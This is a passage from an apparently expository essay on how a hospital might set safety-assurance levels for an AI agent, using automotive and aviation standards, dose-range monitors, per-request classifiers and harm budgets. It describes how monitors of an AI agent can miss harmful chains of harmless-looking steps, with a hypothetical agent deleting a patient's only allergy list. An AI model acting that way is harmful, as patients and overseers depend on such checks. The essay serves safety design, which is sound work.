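Separation has its own risks. In aircraft, the autothrottle controls engine thrust and the autopilot controls pitch, but thrust and pitch each affect both speed and flight path. Rushby quotes an account of the two systems constantly upsetting each other, especially in turbulence. Similarly, the hospital's calendar agent might move an operation without the change reaching the letter agent, and the patient might then stop a blood thinner on the wrong day. A single agent with access to both the calendar and the letters might notice the mismatch.

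### Putting the high level on a simple check

Engineers can also divide a demanding safety requirement between two parts. ISO 26262 calls this ASIL decomposition, and part 9 of the standard sets out the rules. An ASIL D requirement can become a pair of requirements at levels B and B, C and A, or D and QM. If QM counts as 0 and ASIL A to D count as 1 to 4, the levels of the two parts add up to the original level.

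Each part must satisfy the original requirement by itself, and the two must be sufficiently independent. Freedom from interference is not enough, because a single cause could make both parts fail even if neither disturbs the other. For example, a check that compares a dose with the agent's summary of the order would miss a mistake in the summary. The parts would also lack independence if the agent could change the check's list of permitted doses during maintenance.

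The hospital could assign ASIL D to a small conventional program and QM to the agent. BMW uses a similar idea in cars. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes a system that keeps a car in its lane while the driver supervises. A driver cannot overcome extreme steering even with both hands on the wheel, so a limiter with ASIL D restricts how sharply the system can steer, which it can do without recognising the road. The car can still drift out of its lane within the limit, but the driver can usually correct that, so the rest of the system usually gets QM.

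The hospital equivalent is a program that rejects doses outside a drug's permitted range. Suppose the range is 2.5 to 60 mg and the doctor has ordered 5 mg. The table compares this check with a program that reads the signed order.

| Mistake | Dose-range check | Comparison with the signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters 500 mg | Catches it | Catches it |
| Agent enters 50 mg | Misses it | Catches it |
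| Agent enters 5 mg for another patient called Lee | Misses it | Catches it if that patient has no such order |
| Agent leaves a stopped drug on the list | Misses it | Catches it only if the program also looks for orders that the agent has not carried out |
| Doctor orders 50 mg by mistake and the agent copies it | Misses it | Misses it |

The range check works like the steering limiter, with the pharmacist in the role of the driver. But even if the pharmacist reliably catches the wrong doses that pass the check, those doses are ASIL B in HARA, not QM. If the pharmacist cannot see the order, those doses are ASIL D, and the range check hasn't lowered the agent's level.

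Werling and colleagues explain that the limiter solution also fails for cars that do not rely on a driver to step in. In those cars, every component that detects or responds to danger has to be dependable. A hospital that removes the pharmacist's check to save time would put its agent in the same position.

Tan describes the underlying problem as one where a check can be correct without testing the right requirement. A program can reliably check whether a dose is between 2.5 and 60 mg, but the hospital needs to know whether it is the dose the doctor ordered. In Tan's case study, an AI-written program for designing part of an aircraft wing passed all 23 automatic checks. The later stress results also looked favourable, but there wasn't enough evidence that the calculation was sufficiently accurate, so Tan referred them to an engineer to judge.

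The comparison with the signed order is much better, but if a program can look up the correct dose, the agent has little left to do.

### The aviation counterpart

The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists three architectural options in DO-178C: partitioning, multiple dissimilar versions of the software, and safety monitoring. Safety monitoring lets developers lower the monitored software's level to the one that applies to loss of its function. The monitor must be independent, cover the relevant faults, and be assigned the level for the worst failure condition it guards against.

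The hospital could save a lot. Losing the medication function has only a minor effect if staff know about it, so the agent could drop from level A to level D if a level A monitor stopped every dangerous error. But the medication lists got level A because new orders might go unrecorded. A range check examines only the entries the agent makes, so it would not detect a missing order and could not justify the lower level.

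For destructive commands, a simple limit is more promising. Without interpreting the request, a program could block any command that changes more than, say, 20 current patient records. This would prevent the agent from corrupting every record with one command. As with payments, the program would also need to limit the total number of records changed over a longer period.

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that engineers should often keep AI out of the safety function. In their example, a car uses AI for smooth cruise control but avoids collisions with simple rules and radar or lidar. If the AI behaves badly, the safety function steps in more often. The bad behavior is then a reliability problem, which usually requires less assurance than a safety problem.

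Winther and Fredriksen also distinguish between monitoring an AI system's outputs and monitoring their effects. If the situation changes slowly, a monitor can let the AI act and intervene later. The hospital could do this for medication lists by comparing them with all current orders shortly before each drug round, but this would be too late for a deletion.

If the same controls provide both normal operation and safety, Winther and Fredriksen also require evidence that the monitor will detect trouble in time, that the older control system can restore safety, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can stop it from doing so. For the hospital, the older system is probably staff entering orders by hand. They need enough time and practice to take over when the check rejects the agent's work.

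### Choosing a level for each request

A fixed level does not account for the agent's current task. Tan therefore assigns assurance to individual units of work. The wing design had 17 units. Some used AI with automatic checks, and others used conventional software or human judgement. Tan made these choices before the work started, but a hospital might want to make them as each request arrives.

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that include AI, offers rules for such decisions. Staff rate how well defined a task is, how easily they can verify the result, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has performed that type of task. A table converts the ratings into a tier of autonomy. If the agent has an established record of updating medication lists and a program can easily verify the result, it gets Tier 2. It would get Tier 3 for a task where an error would have only minor consequences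 and the other ratings were the same.

An AI system starts as "unproven" on any type of task it hasn't done, whatever its general abilities. The first time someone asks the hospital agent to merge two patients' files, the task is therefore "AI-restricted". This rule is stricter than relying on the developer's assessment of the whole model, and it fits Slutzky and Slor's finding that safe behaviour may not carry over to new tasks.

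HAIF determines how much freedom the agent has, not how rigorously developers built it. To vary rigour during use, the hospital would need several components already built to different levels of rigour. It could use a general language model for thank-you letters and a carefully tested program for medication updates.

The classifier that chooses between them would then need level A, because if it mistakes a dangerous task for a routine one, the better-tested program never receives the task. If the classifier misjudged 1% of the 155 daily tasks that need level A, it would send about 566 of them a year to a component with a lower level. Using another language model as the classifier would not help, since it would be no easier to assure than the agent, and SafeGate's trouble with ambiguous commands suggests that it might not ask for clarification when it should.

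Conventional software can do better if it classifies tool calls instead of requests. A program can detect that the agent is about to change a dose without understanding the clerk's sentence. It can send every such call to the higher-rated component, even if the clerk asked only for a letter.

But a harmful sequence may consist of actions that each look harmless. Suppose the agent labels a patient's only allergy list as a duplicate, a label staff can easily remove. A week later, a clerk asks it to delete all duplicates, which is a routine job, and it deletes the allergy list. Language-model judges also failed to recognise the escalating chains in Owiredu-Ashley's test, although the test had only three such chains.

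The hospital could give a whole task the highest level that any of its steps has needed. This would help within a task, but it would help with a chain that takes a week only if the hospital kept the higher level in force for that long, and most of the agent's work would then soon be at level A again. A better safeguard for this example is to check the records before deleting anything, and to stop if the deletion would leave a current patient without an allergy list.

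### Replacing levels with a budget for harm

Even in aviation, software could be approved without integrity levels, because the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to meet the agency's rules. For automated cars, *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) proposes replacing HARA's ratings with limits on how often each kind of harm may happen.

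Their first objection to HARA is that a car that makes its own decisions can face a virtually infinite number of driving situations. The car's decisions also affect its exposure. Suppose a fault limits braking to 4 m/s². Analysts can estimate how often the driver of an ordinary car needs to brake harder than that. But an automated car that detects the fault can slow down and leave more space, so it rarely needs to. Analysts who start from exposure are therefore assuming something about the design they are supposed to assess.

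This also makes it harder to define a hazard separately from the situation. Weak brakes may be dangerous at one speed and harmless at another, and an automated car sets its own speed. HARA also uses one exposure rating for conditions that vary by time and place, such as snow, while the car could respond to the conditions it encounters.

Much of this applies to the hospital agent. It chooses whether to open the command line while drafting a letter, so its exposure depends partly on its own behaviour. The objection about situations is even stronger here, because staff can ask for anything.

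Warg and colleagues instead start with classes of consequence, each with a maximum frequency. The classes can include unwanted events without injury, such as frightening a pedestrian. Analysts then define types of incident and estimate what share of each type falls into each class. For example, 70% of low-speed collisions with pedestrians might cause light injuries and 30% moderate ones. The safety goal for each type of incident is to keep it below a stated frequency.

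For the hospital, the condition is:

Σᵢ nᵢ × pᵢₖ ≤ Bₖ, for every class k

Here nᵢ is the number of times a year the agent performs task i, pᵢₖ is the average number of class k harms each time, and Bₖ is the number of such harms that the hospital will accept in a year. For each class, the hospital adds up the expected harms from all tasks and compares the total with Bₖ.

The sum still requires a list of tasks. Warg and colleagues avoid the equivalent problem by sorting incidents into types so that every possible incident belongs to exactly one. The hospital could do the same with types such as "patient receives the wrong drug", "staff lack information" and "any other harm". Harm from a request to merge patient files would then count against the budget even if nobody had foreseen the request. An injury would also count even if the agent had correctly followed a mistaken instruction.

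A budget also accounts for the number of parts, but integrity levels may not. Under ISO 26262, thousands of software parts can inherit ASIL A from one safety goal, and any of them might cause the goal to fail. Warg and colleagues point out that the goal still counts as ASIL A regardless of the number of parts. Barrett and colleagues found a similar effect in safety arguments. To be 95% confident in a claim that rested on seven components, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component.

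However, budgets can produce surprising priorities. If letters and maintenance get equal shares of the budget for severe injuries, a maintenance job is allowed to be 120 times as likely to severely injure someone as a letter, because the agent writes 120 times as many letters. The hospital would also need a separate, much smaller budget for accidents that injure many people at once.

Someone also has to decide who bears the risk. Warg and colleagues write that it would hardly be acceptable to let children account for all the deaths allowed in a car's risk budget on the grounds that they are harder to avoid. A hospital could likewise stay within its total limit for harm while concentrating that harm on patients with rare diseases, whose drugs the agent handles worst.

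### How much evidence a budget needs

Suppose the hospital accepts 0.01 severe injuries a year, or one per century, and allocates all of that risk to medication updates. The agent makes 54,750 updates a year, so the limit is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ injuries per update, or one injury per 5.5 million updates.

Tan gives the standard rule that if n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that its rate is within budget, the hospital would therefore need about 16 million updates without a severe injury, which would take 300 years at its present volume. It would take longer if other tasks shared the budget.

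Werling and colleagues call this kind of problem the "approval trap". A car maker that relied only on road tests would need a large fleet and many years to show that an automated car was reasonably safe.

The hospital has an advantage over a car maker because it can test its agent in a copy of the database. If each update took ten seconds, 200 copies of the agent could complete 16 million updates in about nine days. A program could compare each entry with the order and count wrong doses instead of waiting for injuries. But the hospital does not have 300 years of real requests, so it would have to invent most of them, and the invented ones might lack the unusual wording that causes mistakes. The hospital would also have to repeat the tests whenever the developer changed the model.

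Redundancy can reduce the amount of testing needed. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. If they fail independently, the estimated chance that the car does not brake is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure.

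The hospital could apply this to the agent and a separate program that compares doses with orders. If each fails at most once in about 2,300 cases, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in 5.5 million. To show this, the agent would have to make about 7,000 updates without an error, and the program would have to catch all of about 7,000 planted errors. That is 14,000 tests instead of 16 million, but confidence in the combined result could be as low as 90%, because each of the two results has a 5% chance of being wrong.

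The calculation assumes independence. If the program misses 1% of the agent's real errors because they differ from the planted ones, the hospital could exceed its budget 23 times over. The hospital should therefore include the agent's past mistakes in the tests.

A system can also use its budget to adjust its behaviour. Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, in *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, consider a car that may meet a pedestrian stepping into the road. If no vehicle is following, the car can brake harder without risking a rear-end collision, so it can drive faster and stay within its limits. Similarly, the hospital agent could update lists without approval while a pharmacist is on duty and wait for approval at night.

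Warg and colleagues accept that stating a permitted number of deaths and injuries may be controversial. They reply that current standards also allow some harm, but less explicitly. A budget does not determine how developers should build the agent, so Warg and colleagues would still use ISO 26262's methods as evidence against design faults. The hospital would therefore still need a rule for how much care to take where it cannot measure the failure rate.

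| Answer | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Give the whole agent the highest rating | Developers can build and verify a language model at level A | The same rigour for every task, or giving up the agent or its most dangerous tools |
| Separate the tasks | Credentials hold, and errors do not spread through shared records or a shared model | Several agents to maintain, level A for access control, and poorer coordination |
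| Put the high level on a simple check | The check covers every dangerous error and fails independently of the agent | Level A for the check, access to the signed orders, and staff who can take over when it rejects the agent's work |
| Choose a level for each request | The classifier recognises dangerous actions, including those that are harmless separately | Level A for the classifier, several components built to different levels, and records of earlier actions |
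| Set a budget for harm | The hospital can estimate failure rates, and future requests will resemble those it tested | Millions of tests or good evidence of independence, and an explicit decision about how many injuries to accept |
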